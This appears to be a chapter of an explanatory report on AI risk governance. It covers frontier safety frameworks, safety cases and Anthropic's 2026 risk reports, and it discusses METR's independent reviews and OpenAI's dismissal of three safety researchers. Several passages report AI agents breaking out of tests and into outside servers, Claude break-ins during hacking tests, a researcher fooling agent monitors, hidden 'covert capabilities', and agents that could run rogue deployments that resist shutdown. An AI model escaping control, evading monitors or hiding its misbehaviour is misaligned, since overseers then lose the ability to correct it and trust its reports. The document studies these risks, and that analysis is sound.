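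Those conditions are better than none, and the public announcement could discourage casual use of the clause. But the required judgement about overall risk is very uncertain, as earlier sections showed. If two companies had the same clause, each could also cite the other to justify weakening its own safeguards. Suppose both begin by preventing 97.5% of the harm, and a third company releases a model whose safeguards prevent 50%. Both could drop to 90% and still be much more protective than the third, but each would let through four times as much harm as before.

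One advantage of a conditional promise is that a company afraid of losing ground may agree to pause if its competitors do, even if it would refuse to promise an unconditional pause. If enough companies made such promises and could check on each other, the promises could take effect together. At present the companies can't easily check, and they have written incompatible conditions.

By late 2026 both companies were asking for shared rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a proposal to make developers show that their safeguards are adequate before taking AI past each of a series of agreed limits. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not say where the limit should be or how a company would pass the check. Amodei proposed legislation that includes speed limits on self-improving AI.

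### A threshold that is hard to measure

Any shared limit would need a definition that different people can apply and get the same answer. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how difficult that is. A company reaches it in either of two ways. One is to have models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has several parts:

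1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities.
2. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models, in each case without significant help from AI.
3. It must be plausible that automation, and not just more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
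4. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the rate has doubled when the yearly gain reaches 81-fold, not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

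Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 and changed it again in July, when it wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version makes clear that AI does not cross the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose the yearly gain would have dropped from ninefold to threefold without AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI would then be doubling the rate of progress compared with a world without it, but the overall pace would not have risen.

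In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in an unredacted version of the report. With Anthropic's ninefold baseline, that is a yearly gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two, and nobody can measure AI progress finely enough to tell those apart.

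The disagreement ended soon after, on 10 November, when Anthropic disclosed in a filing to US financial regulators that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, because the assessment is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is going.

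Letting expectations count is sensible because benchmark results show how fast research was going when a company built the models, so a company that waits for the results will act months late. In an earlier version of the same filing, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check an expectation without seeing the forecasts behind it, and Zinner found that the filing gave neither the size of the expected acceleration nor its date.

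It is also uncertain how much of a speedup to attribute to AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed AI itself was a large part of the reason. METR needed about 11 weeks with internal data and interviews with staff to reach that view. A company that wants outsiders to apply its threshold would have to give them similar access every time.

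Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to plans that include ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and central logs of all critical AI development. AI would search these logs for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. The company also recommends stronger measures, such as protection against the most privileged employees, including the chief executive, but does not commit to them.

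The same evidence might not put another developer past its own limit. OpenAI sets its Critical level for self-improvement at either a superhuman AI researcher or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose research had sped up threefold would be well past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's.

A company could improve its standard by adding earlier triggers that are easier to measure, as Anthropic's policy suggests. For instance, it could strengthen monitoring once AI completes half of the research tasks that staff assign to it, and again at 80%. Neither figure would show that progress has doubled, but two people counting the same tasks would get nearly the same number. The company would also already have the monitoring in place while it argued about how to define doubled progress.

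### How outsiders grade these standards

Outside groups have begun to grade the frameworks, which makes the gaps easy to compare. The most detailed attempt, the December 2025 study of AI providers' frontier safety frameworks cited earlier, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies and analyses risks, what limits it sets, how it treats the risks, and who is responsible.

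The companies' frameworks scored from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so the companies couldn't score well just by copying each other. Nearly all lacked a numerical risk tolerance, a threshold for pausing development and a systematic search for unknown risks.

The study grades documents, so a company can raise its score by writing a better document without changing what it does. Its criteria closely resemble the design that Campos and colleagues proposed, and the two works share authors, so a framework that controls risk well by another method could score badly. But the companies' low marks for tolerances don't depend much on the choice of criteria, because the frameworks plainly don't contain any tolerances.

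An overall percentage can also hide a critical weakness. A company could score 80% on identifying risks, analysing them and assigning responsibility but 0% on treating them. With equal weights, its overall score would be 60%, far above any real company's, even though it had no safeguards.

Independent experts graded eight companies in six areas for the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, including safety frameworks, current harms, governance and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five, including xAI and Meta, got a D or slightly lower. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep much more powerful AI under control.

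Letter grades are easy to understand, but they depend on the experts' judgement, and the evidence is mostly what companies choose to disclose. A secretive company with good safeguards would probably get a lower grade than it deserved. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, so sceptics may discount its grades, although outside experts assign them.

Grades also go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced its policy within three months of the December 2025 assessments. The text of OpenAI's framework stayed the same, but by the following September the company had a Critical model and safeguards for it that the framework did not describe.

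## Making the release decision and recording the reasons

The developer in the extortion example must not release its model until tests show that the safeguards prevent at least 97.5% of the harm. Someone has to judge whether the test results show this and write down their reasoning, so that colleagues can check it for mistakes before the release.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence consists of the company's test results, records and estimates, and the argument explains why they support that claim.

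Suppose the heating firm wants to show that its assistant's carbon monoxide risk is below the limit of $500 a month. About 10 messages a month mention an alarm. The assistant gives a dangerous answer to one in 2,000 of these, and each dangerous answer costs $2 million, so the expected cost is $10,000 a month, as in the earlier example. The firm adds a filter that passes messages about alarms to an employee. The filter catches all 300 alarm messages in a test, so by the 3/n rule it misses fewer than 1%. This reduces the assistant's part of the risk to less than $100 a month.

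The evidence about the filter is good, but the argument also assumes that the employees give better advice than the assistant did. If they wrongly reassure one customer in 4,000, the risk is about $5,000 a month, ten times the limit, even with a perfect filter. The firm can easily spot this gap once it writes out the argument step by step, because "employees give the right advice" becomes a separate claim with no evidence next to it.

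A conclusion also becomes less certain as it depends on more claims. If a case needs five independent claims to be true and the firm is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 77% sure of the conclusion.

### System cards and risk reports

Outsiders can look for the reasoning behind a release decision in two kinds of document that developers publish. A system card accompanies a single model and mainly describes what that model can do and how it behaved in tests. A risk report, published periodically, covers the whole company's risks.

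Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the company's current policy, and it sets out how a risk report differs from a system card. It covers safeguards and security as well as the models' abilities, and it includes models that Anthropic runs only internally. It also rates the overall marginal and absolute risk at the end of each topic. For example, a system card might show that a model scores highly on biology questions, while in the risk report Anthropic has to judge whether its filters and theft protection are good enough for a model with that score.

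Anthropic first did a practice run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed its models from summer 2025. It published the report alongside an internal review and one by METR. Anthropic removed some text from the public version but let METR and an internal "Stress-Testing Team" read the removed text, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

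A risk report is already out of date when it is published. Anthropic plans one every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition describes the situation on 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5. System cards have to cover the models released between reports.

### How the August 2026 report divides the risk

The most carefully argued part of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings for Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Anthropic counts a model's computation as misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's published rules for Claude's behaviour. The risk is the total catastrophic harm expected from such computations after safeguards.

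Anthropic distinguishes misalignment that arises by accident in training from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose, and lists eight pathways from accidental misalignment to catastrophe. Two involve undermining safety research, two involve helping future misaligned models, two involve escaping the company's control, and two involve harming decisions or research at other AI developers and in governments.

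Within those pathways, it distinguishes three types of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, appearing across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for testing to have missed them. For each type, the calculation is

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

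Anthropic fills in the terms with words:

| Type of misalignment | Does it exist? | How much harm would it do? | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Little | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | No estimate | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | One combined judgement: low expected harm | (same judgement) | Likely |

thezvi points out that these divisions are true by definition, since every risk must fall into one of the categories. They add no evidence. Their use is to show which judgement each conclusion depends on, so that a critic can attack that judgement instead of the overall rating.

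### The claims that carry the weight

Most of the table depends on a claim Anthropic makes elsewhere, that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to misbehave deliberately without leaving signs that the company's checks would detect. If the models do have such capabilities, a clean alignment test is much weaker evidence against unknown misalignment, and safeguards that depend on noticing a problem work less well. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail too.

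Invented figures show how much this matters. Each cell multiplies the three terms in the order of the formula above:

| Type of misalignment | If the claim is right | If the claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × $100 million × 10% = $10 million | 100% × $100 million × 50% = $50 million |
| Unknown and pervasive | 0.1% × $100 billion × 50% = $50 million | 2% × $100 billion × 90% = $1.8 billion |
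| Unknown and context-dependent | 2% × $10 billion × 10% = $20 million | 5% × $10 billion × 50% = $250 million |
| **Total expected harm** | **$80 million** | **$2.1 billion** |

A developer that is 90% sure of the claim should expect 0.9 × $80 million + 0.1 × $2.1 billion, or $282 million. About three-quarters of that comes from the 10% chance that the claim is wrong. The developer would therefore gain much more from testing the claim about covert capabilities than from refining its estimate of known misalignment.

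Anthropic also has to claim that its eight pathways are enough, since it could have missed one, as the bank missed its second fraud. thezvi finds the list useful but not sufficient. Anthropic knew the eight pathways when it prepared its defences, so good defences against them are weak evidence of how it would cope with a ninth. For one pathway, the argument rests partly on Anthropic's belief that it would invest in a safeguard "if required", and thezvi would prefer a commitment that specifies when it would be required.

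The scope has also narrowed. February's report included harm from "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, but thezvi reads the August version as excluding honest mistakes and sloppy code. thezvi thinks this leaves out much of what went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026, when AI agents broke out of a test and most of the harm was incidental to the task they were pursuing. A company that narrows a category should recalculate the old rating under the new definition so that readers can tell how much of any change in the rating reflects a change in risk.

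Part of Anthropic's argument about deliberately engineered misalignment is that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. thezvi objects that someone might plant a flaw for a smaller purpose and cause far more damage than they intended. That seems right, and is a reason to rate this risk by the damage a flaw could do, regardless of what its author intended.

### When seeing no harm is good evidence

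Much of the argument is that the company would have seen a problem if there were one, and it hasn't. This reasoning can be sound, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find one.

Call p the chance, before anyone looks, that a model has some dangerous tendency, and d the chance that the checks would reveal the tendency if it existed. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that it exists is

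p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

Suppose p, the chance that the model has the tendency, is 10% before the search. If the checks would reveal the tendency 90% of the time when it is present, finding nothing lowers the chance to 1.1%. If they would reveal it only 30% of the time, the chance is still 7.2%, and if they could never reveal it, the chance stays at 10%.

A developer can estimate d by planting problems and seeing how many its checks find. Anthropic has deliberately trained misaligned models, and it treats their conspicuous behaviour as some evidence that it would notice a naturally misaligned one. But planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones. A team that finds 18 of 20 planted problems has a detection rate of 90% for problems like those. Its rate may be 30% for a kind that nobody thought to plant, which is the kind the argument is about.

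Repeating the search helps less than it appears to. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of problems would together catch 99%, but if both rely on the same wrong assumption, they will miss the same problems. In Anthropic's case, the shared assumption is largely the claim about covert capabilities. Claude raised a related worry in its assessment, included in the company's report, that training may have fitted the models to the tests.

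The inference also fails when the search misses the relevant records. In July 2026, Anthropic first searched for break-ins by Claude during hacking tests, scanning about 141,000 transcripts and finding three cases. The scan had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic found them in August only because it was assembling files for METR. The fourth break-in happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of February's risk report. So when Anthropic rated that model's sabotage risk "very low but not negligible", the incident had already happened and the company hadn't identified it.

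None of the four break-ins was a catastrophe, and Anthropic's much wider search afterwards found nothing else as serious, which strengthens the case that few such incidents remain. But thezvi fairly questions Anthropic's argument that it would notice misbehaviour, because its models had unintended internet access in those tests some 141,000 times and the company didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted a review.

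Finally, a clean record may only mean that the harm hasn't yet had occasion to appear. In the report's limitations, Anthropic says that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. If they do, years of good behaviour from weaker models would be poor evidence about the next one, however thorough the checks were.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" instead because the recent cybersecurity incidents had increased its uncertainty. This is the right response to evidence that a company's checks miss problems, even when the incidents do limited damage.

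thezvi found the arguments weaker than expected and would lean towards "medium". One of the objections needs no knowledge of AI. Anthropic rated the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low", and a total cannot be lower than one of its parts, so "very low" was never available.

Anthropic has used these undefined ratings inconsistently. In June 2026 it corrected the system card for Mythos 5, because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" and a later section gave it as "very low". It settled on "very low", but seven weeks later the risk report rated a group of models that included Mythos 5 "low". The same report raised the rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" in February to "low", after Anthropic found a lapse in its filters.

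### Why confidence fell on automated research

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", because Claude Opus 4.6 was "far from being able to fully automate" the work. By August it had raised the rating to "low", and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's cybersecurity content, found "noticeably less conviction" behind the new rating. The models now passed nearly all of the best task-based tests, so the results no longer supported a conclusion either way, as had happened with Anthropic's quick biology tests.

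Anthropic turned to other evidence. In one test, CoBench, a model tries to find the root cause of problems that arose inside the company and that its staff have since solved. The test excludes problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, solved reliably. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
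| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Level Anthropic associates with full replacement | 85% |

Model 2 is 22 points short of the 85% threshold, but it scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5, and two more gains of that size would pass the threshold. Mythos 5 also scored below the older Mythos Preview, which suggests that differences of a few points don't mean much. The 85% threshold is a judgement, because no model has ever replaced a research staff and there is therefore no observed score to base it on.

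Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. The evidence from outside AI was even more limited, as the estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one interviewee.

Anthropic describes its threshold, a doubled rate of progress, as an early warning. It mainly fears a runaway in which AI improves the effective scale of AI systems by a factor of 1,000 to 10 billion within a year. The warning may come later than that range suggests. Doubling the rate of progress would turn the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example into an 81-fold gain. A 1,000-fold gain would require only about 3.1 times the normal rate (because 9 to the power 3.1 is roughly 1,000). If Anthropic measures both in the same way, the low end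 of the range it fears is not far past the threshold.

### Who should decide

Who makes a decision matters more when the decision depends heavily on judgement. At the heating firm, the head of customer service is the risk owner, the person accountable for the assistant's harms. She knows the product best and controls the budget for fixing it. But her targets are easier to meet when the assistant handles more messages, so she shouldn't be the only one to approve its release.

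The firm therefore needs a responsible officer outside her department who can block a release, perhaps the manager in charge of gas safety. This officer's pay should not depend on the launch. If the two disagree, the chief executive decides and signs. The board sets the risk limit and should hear about any release that exceeds it or goes ahead over the officer's objection. Internal audit has the narrower job of checking that the tests took place, that the figures in the safety case match the logs, and that the product team met the conditions of approval. The auditors should report to the board because they also check the chief executive's decisions.

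Requiring more people to sign off on a release may add little scrutiny if they don't each examine the evidence themselves. If three people each catch half of all bad releases and examine the evidence independently, 12.5% of bad releases get past all three. If two of them just read the first one's summary, close to 50% may get past.

Employees also need a way to object without going through their own manager. A tester may know that the 300 clean results came after somebody removed the difficult messages from the test, but the board and the auditors may never ask her.

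The firm should record the decision on the day it makes it, because if it writes down its reasons after an accident, it will probably remember them as better than they were. The record should include the exact version of the system, the claims and the evidence, the strongest objection and the answer to it, and who approved or disagreed. It should also list what would reverse the decision. For example, approval could lapse if alarm messages rise above 20 a month, which would double the unprotected risk, or if an employee wrongly reassures a single caller.

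A frontier developer also makes a release decision when it starts using a model internally. Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before internal use and first tried it in places with better controls. The review was much shorter than the one before a public release. It consisted mostly of discussions among the people involved and drew largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. Axios reported that Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2 publicly, so this shorter review was the important one. thezvi welcomes the review but suggests that the main review should come before internal use if that is where the greatest danger lies.

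### The approval rules at three developers

Anthropic's policy ordinarily requires approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board must also approve when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. Executives under commercial pressure will find that argument attractive, so the additional check makes sense.

The weakness is that someone has to decide whether marginal risk plays a "major role", and the executives who want the approval write the first draft. A firmer rule would require board approval whenever the absolute rating exceeded a stated level, regardless of the executives' reasons. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can also ask for an outside review of a risk report. According to thezvi, the trust hadn't done so for the August report, although METR separately reviewed parts of the report.

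Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of employees examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. This makes it clear who is responsible, but the decision-maker can reject the group's advice even when it is right, and the group's objection then protects the public only if the board learns of it in time. Google DeepMind's framework leaves approval to corporate governance bodies, which review the safety case before a general release. A single executive would find it harder to overrule a committee, but when a committee makes a bad decision, it may be hard to say who was at fault.

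In all three arrangements, the final decision stays inside the company, with people who gain from a release. Anthropic's overall conclusion in February shows how this can affect the reasoning. The company judged that its development and release of models passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because they kept it in a position to do beneficial things, such as safety research and informing the public. Some of those benefits are real, but nearly any profitable release helps a company stay in that position, so the argument can't be used to decide which models should be released. A better record would weigh the benefits of the particular model against its risks.

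### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several decisions that news reports tended to treat as one. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic delayed the next model's main training from November to January and moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects including alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay. The stated aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

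Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also limited the internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on both decisions and on possibly extending the training delay if progress is unsatisfactory in January.

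Of these decisions, the pause on releases looks most like a safety case in practice. The company had to show that its filters were good enough, and it held the models back because the evidence didn't support that. The pause ends when the filters improve, whereas the training delay had a set date from the start. Outsiders could check the decision if Anthropic published the standard and the measured result, for example that the filters miss 4% of dangerous requests and must miss less than 1%.

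The cost of the delays is harder to determine. Amodei called them costly, yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, eleven days after its stock market debut. Investors may have thought that a safer company was worth more, or that six weeks hardly mattered. Nolan also notes that the announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been Anthropic's closest allies.

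The episode shows that Anthropic's chief executive can hold back a product and is sometimes willing to. But approval rules exist mainly for cases where the chief executive wants to go ahead and the responsible officer or the staff object, and the episode doesn't show what happens then.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni is more directly relevant to dissent. Tech Times UK reported it on 2 October 2026 in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), and OpenAI gave its account a week later. Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) is the fullest report of both sides.

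OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust, denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI itself had brought in METR to investigate the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. The researchers sent the letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and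 warned that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI legitimately needs to protect some information, such as the details of its security, and it might be unable to prove a leak without repeating what was leaked. The researchers know what their managers told them, but they are partly inferring the company's motives. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work, especially if nobody has said exactly what an outside evaluator may see. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the case as a dispute over how staff can work with such evaluators.

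Even if the dismissals were entirely justified, they could make OpenAI's other safety evidence less reliable. Suppose ten employees know about a flaw in a model, and each has an independent 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 97%. If a dismissal that they don't understand lowers each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to 40%. The executives would hear fewer complaints and might wrongly conclude that there were fewer problems.

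A company can lower this risk before any dispute arises by listing what employees may share with a named evaluator, appointing someone to answer questions about unclear cases within a day, and promising not to discipline anyone for following those answers. If it still needs to dismiss someone who works with an evaluator, people whose own work the evaluator isn't examining should make the decision. A board committee could then read the full file and tell staff which rule the person broke, without publishing the sensitive material.

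## Having independent reviewers check the assessment

Everyone who has checked the assessment so far works for the company and could lose their job for disagreeing. An outsider has less to fear from objecting and may question assumptions that the staff take for granted. "Independent review" can mean testing a model, reviewing the company's reasoning, or auditing whether the company followed its own rules, and each of these requires different access.

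### Testing, reviewing and auditing

| Job | Question | Access the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | What can the system do, and do its safeguards work? | The system itself, with safeguards on and off, and enough time to try hard |
| Reviewing | Does the evidence support the company's conclusion? | The unredacted assessment, the data behind it, and staff who can answer questions |
| Auditing | Did the company follow its own rules? | Decision records, logs and staff, plus rules precise enough to check |

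At the heating firm, a tester would send the assistant new messages about gas smells. A reviewer would read the safety case and ask why nobody has tested the advice that employees give. An auditor might discover that the firm switched to a new model version in March without repeating its tests, even though its rules required it to. The firm could pass the audit while running a dangerous assistant if its rules were too weak.

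Much of what people call testing is a review of information supplied by the company. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to the model, including its visible reasoning, and ran a few tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR would have had little chance of noticing an error in those scores.

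Testing safeguards can require access from inside the company. One METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the software that watches the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that current AI models would find it very hard to do the same. A tester with access only to the public product could not have made either finding.

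Audits depend on clear rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. An auditor can check whether a board approved a release, but not whether a risk is "low" if the company never defined the word. Cotra, who works at METR, would rather have outsiders investigate as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for evidence. This approach seems right for the hardest questions, but auditors can already check many simpler rules, such as deadlines for tests, and some new laws will require audits.

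### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The first review of this kind, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Anthropic's practice run. METR (2025) obtained the unredacted draft, gathered further evidence in writing and in conversation, and judged the redactions justified on balance. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text.

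The next review was much more critical. It concerned the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, where Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe "very low". Anthropic gave METR additional non-public material, and METR could also use some of what it had learned in an earlier review. METR (2026) published its findings on 8 May and concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating.

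METR's main complaint was about a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Even when the responses are counted correctly, a small survey leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 20 employees all say that the model couldn't replace them, the share of staff who would say otherwise could still be as high as 14%.

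METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could add to the danger by greatly speeding up research, even before automating it fully. METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and evidence that would give earlier warning. After learning what Anthropic planned to change, METR prepared an updated version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which reached the same verdict on the supporting evidence.

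Although METR found Anthropic's argument inadequate, it agreed that the risk was very low. Its own evaluations had shown that the model couldn't do key parts of the research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR appeared only after the model's release, so it couldn't have justified the release decision.

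Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, examined the August report's claims about misaligned models. They had the internal version of the report but no other evidence, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. With that access, a reviewer can find a gap in the argument or a claim that the cited evidence doesn't support, but it is much harder to find out whether the company left out an awkward test result. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

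On 5 November, METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research. For the review, it had a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings.

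In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic added there that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor". The public wording was defensible, because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but a reader would have taken it to mean that the threshold was some way off. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which no outsider could have done without the private text.

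The review was also late. It assessed models as of 15 July but appeared 113 days later. At the pace METR had estimated, the best models' time horizons would have about doubled by then.

### What redaction costs

On the same day, METR published a much larger review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

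METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions, including its estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

The public evidence leaves a lot of room for doubt. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a speedup of 1.9, and other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's warning threshold is a doubling, so an outsider who has only these numbers can't tell whether the company has crossed it. METR's staff also weighed evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public, and even they were not unanimous. METR thought much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it wouldn't have settled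 the matter, but it would have let other researchers argue about which interpretation was best.

Readers who can't see a reviewer's evidence have to decide how far to trust the reviewer. In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's risk is high, and then a reviewer rates it low. If the reviewer is careful, and rates 95% of low-risk companies but only 10% of high-risk ones as low, the chance of high risk falls to 2.6%. If the reviewer is lenient, and rates 95% of low-risk companies and 60% of high-risk ones as low, it falls only to 13.6%. Readers can tell which kind of reviewer they are relying on only by looking at the reviewer's evidence and methods.

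Cotra similarly argues for publishing as much evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can check the evaluators' work. Published evidence would also help competing developers learn which precautions work, since they find it difficult to share safety details privately. Some limits on publication are unavoidable. When METR investigated the July incident at OpenAI, it published a description of its methods but withheld the prompts and code.

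According to Brinsa, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to progress faster. That is a reasonable concern if faster progress is dangerous. But the details are also worth a lot of money to Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the redacting served safety and how much served the business. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

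METR reduced the damage by listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A company could go further with little downside. It could let a second evaluator, with no ties to the first, read the same material and publish its own conclusion. It could also agree to release the redacted parts after a year, when rivals would have less use for them.

### A pilot with four companies

When reviewers check one company's report, that company chooses the questions. METR took a different approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assessed how each used AI agents internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which non-public facts METR could disclose,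 and then wrote a public report on all four.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it highly robust against the company's efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to grow substantially within months.

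No company had the right to approve the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before agreeing to include its non-public information. If one had withdrawn because its results were bad, readers would never have known. Under this design, reviewers also assess companies at regular intervals instead of waiting for a product launch, which makes sense because a company's most capable model may never go on sale.

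### Testing the embedded evaluators for independence

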